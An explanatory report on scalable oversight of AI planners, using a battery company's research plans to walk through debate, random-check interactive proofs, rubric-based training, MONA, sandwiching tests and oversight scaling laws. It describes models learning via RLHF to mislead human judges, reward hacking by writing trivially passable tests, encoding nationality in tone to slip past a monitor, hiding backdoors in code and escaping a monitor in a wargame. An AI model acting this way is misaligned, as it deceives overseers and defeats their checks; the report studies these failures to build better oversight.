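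Human and AI judges also start with different knowledge. People in these experiments knew little about the questions and began at 41 to 64 percent. The better AI judges already knew most of the answers to Carro and colleagues' questions, so they could learn little from the debates and might be misled by them. With a new additive, neither a person nor a model could have learned the answer in advance. Elasky and colleagues' tasks are closer to this case because the judge had to check a new solution, although a computer could ultimately verify it.

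Assigning consultants a position to argue makes consultancy look worse than it would be in use. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges were right 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37 percent when it argued for a wrong one. Consultants were assigned the right answer half the time, but a real planner will be right more often or less often than that. The table applies the two figures to planners of different quality, on the rough assumption that judges would react to them the same way.

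| How often the planner is right | Always trusting it | Questioning it alone | Hearing a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% | 70% |

If a planner is right 90 percent of the time, always trusting it gives the most correct judgments and debate gives the fewest. But always trusting it catches no bad plans. By the same figures, questioning alone would catch 37 percent of them and debate about 70 percent. When a plan could put faulty cells into customers' homes, catching bad plans matters more than overall accuracy. Debate would probably catch fewer than 70 percent in practice, because a judge who knows which side a reliable planner is on will favor that side.

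The debaters' incentives matter too. Rahman and colleagues' models argued from sources, and Carro and colleagues' models kept their arguments consistent, but Liu and colleagues' models followed instructions to exploit bias. Training rewards whatever wins, so it could produce either kind of debater. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training with a weaker model as judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

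### Questioning with a known chance of error

None of these experiments shows how many questions are enough for the manager to ask. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) addresses this problem with a tool from theoretical computer science called an *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. The verifier picks its questions so that a false claim has a known chance of failing each one, whatever the prover answers.

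Suppose the planner submits a table of simulated voltage limits for all 20,000 molecules, and the manager suspects it made up many of them. She picks a molecule at random, asks for the input file, and has an engineer rerun the simulation. If the result doesn't match, she rejects the table. Otherwise she picks another molecule, and she accepts the table once she reaches a number of matches she chose in advance.

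Two numbers determine how much each successful check is worth.

- *q* is the highest chance that a correctly performed check will pass a false claim. If at least half of the results are made up, and a made-up result never matches, q is 0.5.
- *c* is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. Suppose it is 0.98.

In the worst case, a check that the engineer performs incorrectly always passes. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

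1 − c × (1 − q) = 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51

This probability multiplies across repeated checks, so a false claim passes five of them with a probability of at most 0.51^5, or 3.5 percent. But each check also adds a chance of rejecting a genuine table. If the planner always supplies the right file, a genuine table passes five checks with a probability of at least 0.98^5, or 90.4 percent.

| Checks | Chance of accepting a table that is half made up (at most) | Chance of accepting a genuine table (at least) |
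|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 81.7% |

If the manager wants to accept at most 5 percent of false tables and at least 90 percent of genuine ones, these bounds guarantee both only with exactly five checks.

The calculation works well here because a false table fails half of the possible checks, but it works badly when there is only one fault. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where each check examines one requirement at random. If a single requirement fails and people perform 90 percent of checks correctly, an organiser needs more than 300 successful checks to reduce the chance of error to 5 percent, so going through the whole list would be quicker.

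Several small checks can still be better than one large one. In another of their examples, a person with a fixed amount of effort either multiplies two matrices in full or runs five quick random tests of the result. The full calculation would expose any error if done correctly, but people make mistakes in long calculations, so the person accepts a wrong result with a probability of up to 6.2 percent. With the five tests, the limit is 3.3 percent. These figures depend on assumptions about how tiring each task is. If the full calculation were half as demanding, it would also meet the 5 percent target.

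### When the checks are not independent

For this to work, q and c must hold at every point in the review, whatever has happened before, even if the planner has adapted its answers to earlier questions or the engineer has become tired. The checks don't have to be independent, but a success rate averaged over many people or checks isn't enough.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the engineer has set up the software wrongly, so that every result appears to match. The engineer still performs 98 percent of checks correctly on average, as before, but the mistakes now all occur together. A table that is half made up passes ten checks about 2.1 percent of the time, rather than 0.1 percent, and further checks cannot bring this below 2 percent. A second engineer with separately installed software would help more than another ten checks by the first.

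The choice of questions can also undermine the guarantee. If the manager asks only about molecules that come up in conversation, the planner can steer her toward results it really calculated. Zhang and colleagues solve this by reserving a fixed chance of a random check in every round. If she tosses a coin each time, checking a molecule of her choice on heads and a random one on tails, q rises from 0.5 to 0.75. She then needs 11 successful checks instead of five to stay below 5 percent. In the rounds where she chooses, she could pursue objections an opponent raised in a debate. These may well lead her to a fault sooner, but the chance that they will is unknown.

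Without such prepared checks, questioning cannot guarantee that a supervisor will catch wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 challenge answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 6 percent of the defences. When they also told Sonnet that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should stay convincing, Haiku accepted 9 percent, a difference that could be chance. On a much harder exam, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the wrong first answers without any change and only 25 percent of the right ones. In a stronger pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5 and accepted 37 percent of the wrong answers and 74 percent of the right ones.

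Nobody has yet measured how reliably people perform such checks, and for many claims in the battery plan the manager could not justify any value of q. To test for the storage fault, she could warm charged cells one at a time. If a bad additive made at least one cell in ten swell, and the engineer noticed swelling 98 percent of the time, a bad additive would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 30 cells. But the "one in ten" figure is itself a claim about chemistry. If the true figure were one in a hundred, that chance would be about 75 percent.

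## Training a planner without the final outcome as its reward

Questioning and debate help the manager judge a plan that a model has already written, but she also wants a planner that writes better plans. Developers usually train one by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes many outputs, each receives a reward based on criteria that someone has to choose, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

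### Rewarding the outcome or the plan

The company could reward the outcome it cares about, such as the number of cycles the cells last, but each reward takes 650 days to arrive, and training needs a great many of them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used on the order of 100,000 scored outputs when training models directly on an expert's scores. Also, if the planner's plans specify how the engineers measure battery life, it may learn to raise the measured battery life without improving the battery.

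The alternative is to reward the plan itself rather than its outcome. An automated grader can score thousands of plans a day, and the bad plans the planner writes early in training do no harm because nobody carries them out. But the planner then learns to write plans that the grader scores highly, and these may only look sound.

### Models that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can happen under ordinary training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a language model's outputs, train a *reward model* to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

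Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

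| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. People approved more of the work, but it was correct barely more often.

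The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so the judges relied more on writing their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. So the flawed reward was probably to blame, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a probe on the new programs. It did little better than chance, although it had almost perfectly detected flaws that other researchers had trained a model to plant.

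The models had about 7 billion parameters, and every problem had a known answer. The manager grading a battery plan would have more than ten minutes, but extra time would not give her the knowledge she needs to find the error.

### Grading plans with a hidden rubric

A grader can judge plans better if it has information that the planner lacks. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gave the grader a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements for a plan, taken from published papers.

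1. A language model reads a paper and writes up to three research goals. For each, it lists 15 requirements that a good plan should meet and summarises the paper's own solution.
2. Another model keeps the ten best requirements for each goal and the best goal from each paper.
3. The planner sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words. Without a limit, plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on every requirement.
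4. A *frozen* copy of the original model, meaning one that training does not change, grades the plan with the rubric and the summary in view. A requirement counts as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines. For example, it must give specific details and have no overlooked flaw.
5. The reward is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan breaks the length limit or the required format. Training compares eight plans for the same goal and makes the above-average ones more likely.

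Suppose a planner writes four battery plans that meet 3, 5, 5 and 7 of the ten requirements. The average reward is 0.5, so training favors the last plan, discourages the first and has little effect on the other two. The grader doesn't have to be more capable than the planner, because checking whether a plan includes untreated cells for comparison is easier than remembering to include them.

Goel and colleagues trained Qwen-3-30B, an open model, on 6,872 goals from machine learning papers. Twenty-five experts then compared its plans with those of the untrained model on 100 new goals, with three experts for each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. They also found its plans sounder and expected better results from them, but preferred them only 44 percent of the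 time on clarity and 36 percent on feasibility. The training had made the plans more complicated, probably because the frozen grader was bad at detecting unnecessary work.

The researchers trained separate models on medical papers and on preprints from eight quantitative fields. Three stronger models graded the plans these models wrote. The table shows the average share of requirements that each model's plans met in its own domain.

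| Source of the goals | Before training | After training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning papers | 25.6% | 31.4% | 23% |
| Medical papers | 39.6% | 45.0% | 14% |
| Preprints in eight fields | 27.3% | 30.6% | 12% |

The model trained on medical papers improved by 17 percent on the preprints, more than the model trained on preprints did. It probably learned general habits of good planning, such as justifying each choice, more than medical facts. The battery company would benefit from such habits too, but its planner could not learn from them whether an additive releases gas.

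The graders disagreed about whether the medical plans were better overall. GPT-5 chose the trained model's plan in 61 percent of direct comparisons, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it in 29 percent.

### What a rubric from one paper misses

The experts considered 84 percent of the requirements necessary for a good plan. Some of the others may penalise a plan just for differing from the paper. For example, one goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they learn to use software tools, and one requirement was that the method compare consecutive versions to determine when to stop revising. The original researchers presumably did it that way, but a plan that stopped after a fixed number of revisions might work equally well.

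A rubric also leaves out whatever the paper left out. If a battery paper reports no test of charged cells stored in the heat, the rubric will not require that test, and training will give the planner little reason to include it. Published papers mostly report projects that succeeded, so they contain few lessons from failure. The company could write more rubrics from its own failed trials and from the list of past product failures it would give a critic.

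Nobody carried out any of the plans in the study, so the experts' preference has the same weakness as the advance scores in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rubrics to measure how well models plan, rather than to train them. The research ideas come from 200 papers at ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, excluding papers that were online before the models' training data ended. The grader answers yes-or-no questions about each plan's contents, such as whether it cites a particular earlier paper "or similar work". GPT-5 wrote the best plans. Giving models tools to search for and read papers did not improve their plans.

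Two people graded the same plans independently and agreed on 88 percent of the questions, so it seems fairly easy to tell whether a plan mentions something. The AI judges were less reliable. All five that Huang and colleagues tested were too lenient, giving plans credit for missing elements more often than they rejected elements that were present.

A lenient grader does more harm in training than in a test, because the planner can learn which vague phrases the grader accepts as real answers. Goel and colleagues trained a smaller planner with a grader that only checked whether each requirement was addressed. The planner met 20 percent of requirements, compared with 30 percent when the grader also applied the general guidelines.

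### When a grader stops being useful

Even the stricter grader eventually became unreliable. In Goel and colleagues' main experiment, its scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, stopped keeping pace. The plans had started to include superfluous details, which the weaker grader may have wrongly rewarded. This is *over-optimisation*, in which further training raises the grader's score without improving the work. Goel and colleagues therefore used the planner from step 100.

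Ye and Benton explain mathematically when a grader still helps. A plan's *advantage* is the grader's score for it minus the average score of all plans for the same goal. Under simplifying assumptions, a small step of training changes the expert's average score in proportion to

average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

The invented figures below show four plans from early in training and four from later on.

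| Grader's advantage | Expert's score, early | Expert's score, late |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 40 | 70 |
| −1 | 50 | 70 |
| 0 | 60 | 66 |
| +3 | 70 | 62 |

Early on, the average is (−80 − 50 + 0 + 210) / 4, or 20, so training on the grader's scores also raises the expert's scores. Later the plans are better, but the grader gives its highest score to the one with the most padding. The average is then (−140 − 70 + 0 + 186) / 4, or −6, so more training lowers the expert's scores.

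Ye and Benton tested ways to correct the grader in time. Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment of proposed alignment research projects, another copy of Haiku graded the plans, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. The upper limit was the score the planner reached when trained directly on Opus's scores. With an unchanged grader, the planner closed 39 percent of the gap between its starting score and that limit before Opus's scores began to fall.

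The most successful method paused training at regular intervals so that Opus could review the planner's latest plans and Ye and Benton could train the grader on those reviews. This recovered the whole gap with about a tenth as many expert reviews. Putting advice based on the reviews into the grader's prompt required even fewer reviews, but recovered only about 35 percent of the gap, no more than leaving the grader unchanged.

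In a parallel experiment with short stories, a grader that learned only from the expert's numerical scores stopped being useful within 200 steps of each update. A grader that learned from full written reviews stayed useful much longer, and the reviews worked equally well without the scores. The company's electrochemist should therefore write down what is wrong with each plan instead of just rating it.

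The method would still take a lot of a human expert's time. At two hours each, 10,000 reviews (a tenth of 100,000) would take an electrochemist who works 100 hours a month almost 17 years. Even if the method recovered the whole gap, the planner would only satisfy the expert as well as if the expert had graded every plan. If the electrochemist overlooks storage tests, the planner will learn to leave them out.

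### Rewarding each step separately

A planner that works in stages can also earn undeserved reward by using an early step to set up a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes a training method that removes the incentive to do this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the model to choose the action at step t that leads to the highest expected total of present and future rewards:

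r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA trains each step only on

I(t) + A(t)

where I is the immediate reward for the step and A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The planner can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

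Suppose the battery planner first chooses a test procedure and then an additive. One procedure rests the cell for ten minutes between cycles and the other for two hours. The engineers run a quick charging test, and the planner's second reward depends on how well the cell holds its charge. The manager sees no important difference between the procedures, but approves slightly less of the long rest because it is slower. She does not know that one additive causes damage that partly reverses during a long rest, which makes the cell look healthier than it would in normal use.

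| Rest between cycles | Approval of the procedure | Additive that scores best | Test reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.70 | A sound one | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 2 hours | 0.68 | The damaging one | 0.90 | 1.58 |

With γ set to 1, ordinary training favors the total of 1.58, and the planner learns the trick. Under MONA, the first step earns only the approval, so the planner learns to choose the ten-minute rest (0.70) over the long one (0.68). It then picks the sound additive, which scores best under that procedure. The manager doesn't have to discover the trick for this to work. But if she had slightly preferred the long rest for another reason, MONA would have taught the planner to choose the long rest and then the damaging additive.

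Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training using identical rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

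In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged the text. The model trained with MONA performed about as well as a model can without using nationality.

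The MONA paper also uses a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but the MONA agent did not.

For MONA to work, the approval must be a prediction that doesn't depend on what happens next. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions a frozen model made after reading the rewritten applications, and the planner soon learned to pass nationality to that model. The manager would make a similar mistake if she tried both procedures with an old copy of the planner and approved the one with the higher test result.

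This makes it harder to keep a forecaster accurate with fresh measurements, as Lin and colleagues did. If the planner can distort those measurements, the distortions will influence later approvals. The company could reduce this risk by having engineers take the new measurements using a procedure the planner did not choose.

### What MONA gives up

MONA discourages good plans whose value the overseer cannot foresee. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, its Move 37 looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by her own prediction of its value would have discouraged it. An electrochemist might likewise discourage a battery planner from proposing an odd but excellent mixture of additives. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and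 correct reward hacking in those systems.

MONA also cannot prevent a trick that needs only one step. In the programming experiment, a model could write a program that just stores the expected answer to each test. If the battery planner writes its whole plan in one step, as a single document, it can still learn to make the plan more convincing without making it better. MONA would be more useful if the planner proposed a test procedure, received a score, and only then proposed additives. Shorter steps are usually easier to judge, but the manager or her grader then has to judge more of them.

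### Training for truth-seeking

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, AI safety researcher Josh Clymer proposes rewarding agents for how they form their beliefs, even when nobody knows which beliefs are correct. Graders would give agents research questions and score how they respond to evidence and whether they identify the important uncertainties. Agents that learn good habits this way could then keep investigating until they know more than their graders.

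The manager could grade some of this without knowing chemistry. Suppose a fifth of additives work, and a quick test passes 80 percent of those that work and 20 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 additives, the test passes 16 of the 20 good ones and 16 of the 80 bad ones. So when an additive passes, an agent should raise its forecast from 20 to 50 percent. An agent that jumps to 90 percent deserves a low score, even if the additive later turns out to work.

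Clymer would avoid questions on which the graders already have strong opinions. He would also train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them research and debate an important question at length before giving a combined answer. To check that the training works, developers could exclude everything after 2020 from the training data, then test whether the agents forecast later events better than people do and rediscover major results.

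He acknowledges that good habits on tasks people can grade may not carry over to harder ones. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalisation only partly support the hope that they will. He expects research skill to carry over eventually, but an agent could do excellent research and still tell its readers what they want to hear, because in training it only had to make its reasoning look reasonable to people.

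The graders' views will also influence the agents, even on questions that seem neutral. Clymer accepts some of this bias because the agents only have to reach better conclusions than people would without them.

His most serious concern is that an agent may be pursuing approval or some hidden goal, and will seek the truth only as long as that earns a reward. The proposal does not solve this problem. Developers would need other research to rule out such goals at the start, and the agents would then have to watch one another for signs of change as their work became more complex.

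One commenter on the post points out that a model's mistakes can be so subtle that finding them takes longer than doing the work oneself. Clymer replies that training would teach agents to look for such mistakes, but he grants that this depends on people recognising them. Commenters also doubt that agents can learn to carry out long projects from a few examples, because past progress has relied on frequent feedback along the way.

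One commenter also shares Ansh's worry that a capable model could tell which work people can grade. To prevent this, developers might have to withhold so much knowledge that the agent would be of little use. For example, a battery planner that has read the published research could often tell by checking whether anyone has already tested the additive.

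## Testing the oversight procedure where the truth is known

Before the manager relies on any oversight procedure, she needs to know how often it approves bad plans. She can find out by running it on plans whose outcomes somebody already knows, hiding those outcomes from everyone who takes part, and counting the mistakes. If she tested it on new plans, she would have to wait years for their outcomes.

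### Keeping the experts out

Ajeya Cotra proposed such a test, which she called *sandwiching*, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task for which a model has more relevant knowledge than one group of people but less than a second group, the experts. The first group uses the procedure under test to supervise the model, without help from the experts or from anything the experts have written. The experts then score the result.

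In one of Cotra's examples, bilingual people first train a model to translate between English and French. People who barely know one of the languages then try to train one that translates equally well. If they succeed, the procedure has made up for what they don't know.

Bowman and colleagues describe the test as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it is reliable, and the experts then check whether it is. In the outer loop, the researchers improve the procedure and start again. They want a procedure that works on the first attempt, because no expert can point out its mistakes on a problem that nobody can judge.

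A commenter on Cotra's post warned that the most likely failure is a system that looks good to its supervisors but isn't, because people may not understand what they want well enough to ask the right questions. The commenter expected any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback to fail. In reply, Cotra agreed that the experts must stay completely out of the training.

The warning also applies to the experts who do the scoring. An electrochemist who forgets storage tests would give full marks to a battery plan that omits them. Experts also forecast experiments badly, and the specialists in *SciPredict* were right only about a fifth of the time. A test should therefore score plans against measured outcomes where they exist and use experts for the rest.

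### People with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran the first demonstration in 2022 with two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the existing answer keys in place of experts. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level. QuALITY contains questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could ask a chatbot with 52 billion parameters anything they liked, knowing that it often made mistakes.

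| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, individuals closed 55 percent of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 63 percent on the stories. They learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer option in a new conversation, to keep the model from just justifying its earlier answers. For the stories, they asked for quotations and searched the text for them.

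Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each for scoring higher alone (84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY) than the model did. Excluding them fits the design, which needs people who know less than the model, but it makes useless help from the model harder to notice. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would. This feedback probably didn't affect the scores much, since accuracy with the model hardly improved between the first and second half of the work.

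With the model's help, people became overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. On the 84 questions where the combined vote had the highest confidence, it was right 81 percent of the time.

The model's age is a more serious limitation. When asked the exam questions directly, it did only as well as the participants, so each could correct the other's mistakes. GPT-5 Nano, a small and much newer model, scored 78 percent on a harder version of the exam. A person who knows much less than the model has fewer chances to correct it. Recchia and colleagues later argued that the participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

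*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to something closer to a plan. A user who is not a software developer asks a model for a product requirements document, which describes what a piece of software should do. The user can't specify every detail or reliably check the result. An expert who took no part in the writing evaluates the document, and an oversight method does better the closer the user gets to what expert supervision would have achieved. An expert can judge such a document by reading it, but nobody can tell how long a battery will last by reading a plan.

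### A weaker model in place of the person

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *artificial sandwiching*, a weaker model replaces the non-experts, so a test that might otherwise take a week can take an hour. Weak-to-strong training and the debates that Elasky and colleagues ran with AI judges both make this substitution.

One suggested design uses chess. A strong program serves as the expert, and a copy with deliberately added faults serves as the untrustworthy assistant. A weaker program has to learn to play as well as the expert and can ask the assistant for moves. The researchers might have the assistant recommend a random move one time in ten, or a move that looks sensible to a weak player but loses the game. They can then measure how many bad recommendations the weaker program can tolerate before the assistant is no longer useful.

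These tests can leave out an important part of supervision, getting the strong model to understand what the person wants. A debate over two given answers doesn't test this at all. Researchers could test it by giving the weaker model a private goal. For instance, they could tell the weaker model that the battery company cares more about safety than long life, let it question the planner, and check whether the final plan contains a storage test.

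A weak model also makes different mistakes from a person. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people but did not consistently help AI judges. So it makes sense to compare many procedures cheaply with models, then test the best few on people.

### A test for plans

The battery company could test its own oversight in the following way.

1. Choose past plans with measured but unpublished outcomes, as Tu and colleagues did for their private forecasting tasks. About 60 of the company's 300 past trials succeeded, so it could use those and 60 failures. If it used all 300, a reviewer who rejected everything would be right 80 percent of the time.
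2. Add copies of some successful plans with planted flaws, as in the test set for critics, and have a second chemist confirm that each change does harm.
3. Assign people at random to different ways of judging. One group uses the new procedure, another reads the plans unaided, and a third set of decisions just follows the model's own recommendation.
4. Include easy, moderate and hard plans, and report the results separately for each. An electrochemist's accuracy on the same plans could serve as the measure of difficulty.
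5. Instruct the model to mislead the judges about some of the plans. The judges know that this may happen but not when.
6. Set aside a final group of plans and use it only once, after all changes to the procedure are finished.

The company should count bad plans approved and good plans rejected separately, since high overall accuracy can hide dangerous approvals.

The deliberately misleading plans are the hardest part of the test to make realistic, because a model instructed to deceive may do it less skillfully than one that learned to deceive in training. If the procedure fails against the instructed model, the company has good reason to reject the procedure, but success would be much weaker evidence that it works.

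### Planting flaws in research proposals

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built a large test of this kind for machine learning research. They had language models reconstruct experiment proposals from prominent conference papers and then make a damaging change to each. Common changes were to give one method more tuning than its rival, or to alter two things at once so that nobody could tell which had caused the result. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the typical change affected only 2 percent of the text. The researchers removed pairs of original and altered proposals that were easy for several models, which left 1,858 pairs.

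Each model had to pick the sounder proposal in each pair. It judged every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9 percent. Order mattered a great deal for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66 percent of individual judgments, but in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs.

An overseer normally sees one plan, without a sound version to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each proposal on its own from 0 to 100, every model did worse than when it compared two proposals directly. Opus 5 gave the sound proposal the higher score in 68.8 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A company that tests its critics on pairs of plans will therefore probably overestimate how well they judge a single plan.

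Many of the errors came from poor judgement rather than missing knowledge. In one case, a model identified that a proposal gave its method information it should not have had, but chose that proposal because it disclosed the leak. In other cases, models treated common practice or extra detail as a sign of quality. Two of the models did better on the harder pairs when told that one of the proposals contained a flaw, and better still when told what kind of flaw it was.

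Checking the planted flaws proved necessary. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and from their verdicts Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86 percent of the benchmark is valid. Most of the rejected changes altered the method, but reviewers saw them as reasonable alternatives or were unsure that they did harm. Among the pairs that three strong models had all failed, only 66 percent were valid. If 14 percent of the battery company's planted flaws were harmless, a perfect reviewer would seem to miss 14 percent of them.

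### Blinded tests of safety researchers

A 2025 proposal would apply the same idea to people who work on AI safety. They would receive research that contains faults, or a faulty model, without knowing where the faults are, and the organisers would count how many they find. It stems from a concern that early success with AI systems that do research could make people complacent about checking the systems' work. If experienced researchers miss fairly simple faults, they will probably miss subtle ones too, even when no model is trying to deceive them.

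The proposal's author now thinks the original experiment mostly would not work as designed, but that a similar one might be worth trying. In the closest earlier exercise, several teams of interpretability researchers investigated a model that others had tampered with. That exercise tested the teams' tools for looking inside a model, whereas the proposed experiment would test how well people judge finished research.

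Blinding matters because a reviewer who knows something is wrong will search harder. The graduate reviewers in *Tampered ML* knew every pair contained a tampered proposal, so their results don't show how many flaws they would have found in ordinary work. A realistic test would mix a few faulty reports into a much larger number of normal ones and keep the proportion secret from the reviewers.

The faults must also resemble the ones AI systems make. Faults that a person invents may be easier to find than errors that survive training on human approval, so the test could make reviewers look better than they are. The organisers could reduce this problem by collecting real errors from AI-written research that later experiments exposed.

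### How many judgements are enough

Suppose judges are right 70 percent of the time when they read plans alone, and the company hopes a new procedure will raise this to 80 percent. It wants at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of independent judgements needed in each group:

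n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. The products in the second bracket measure how much individual judgements vary. The required number rises quickly as the improvement gets smaller.

| Accuracy without the procedure | Accuracy with it | Judgements per group |
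|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 70% | 80% | about 290 |
| 75% | 80% | about 1,090 |

Several people can judge each plan, but a plan that misleads one of them will probably mislead others. By the formula that Kohli used for panels of AI judges, six verdicts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3), or 2.4 independent ones. Six judges for each of the 120 balanced plans would give the company the equivalent of 288 independent verdicts per group, which is almost exactly enough. That requires 720 actual verdicts per group, or 72 people judging ten plans each. Few companies would pay for this, which is another reason to narrow down the procedures with AI judges first.

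Even a large test reveals little about rare disasters. A procedure that catches all 60 dangerous plans in a test could still miss nearly 5 percent of such plans in the long run. With that miss rate, it would catch 60 in a row about once in 20 tests.

### When the planner gets further ahead

A procedure that works today may fail with a better planner. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's success depends on the difference in ability between it and its opponent. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which one side acted as the overseer and the other tried to defeat it.

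- In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge picks between two debaters who argue opposite answers.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, a monitor tries to stop it, and a narrator decides what happens.

From the results, Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, using the Elo system from chess:

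chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one game in 11, or 9 percent.

They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They propose that skill at a game is flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. For example, two perfect players of tic-tac-toe will always draw, however intelligent they are otherwise. The three stages appeared in a simple counting game.

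Oversight depends on whether added capability helps the overseer or its opponent more. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better overseers but not noticeably better opponents, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, added capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden functions worked, not because they concealed them better.

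Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in steps, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the trusted model in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both are equally capable. A single step then succeeds half the time. With two steps, each overseer faces an opponent only 200 points more capable and wins 76 percent of the time, so both steps succeed 0.76 × 0.76, or 58 percent, of the time. With three steps, the figure is 56 percent. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 9 percent of the time and two steps only 6 percent, so dividing the gap lowers the chance of success.

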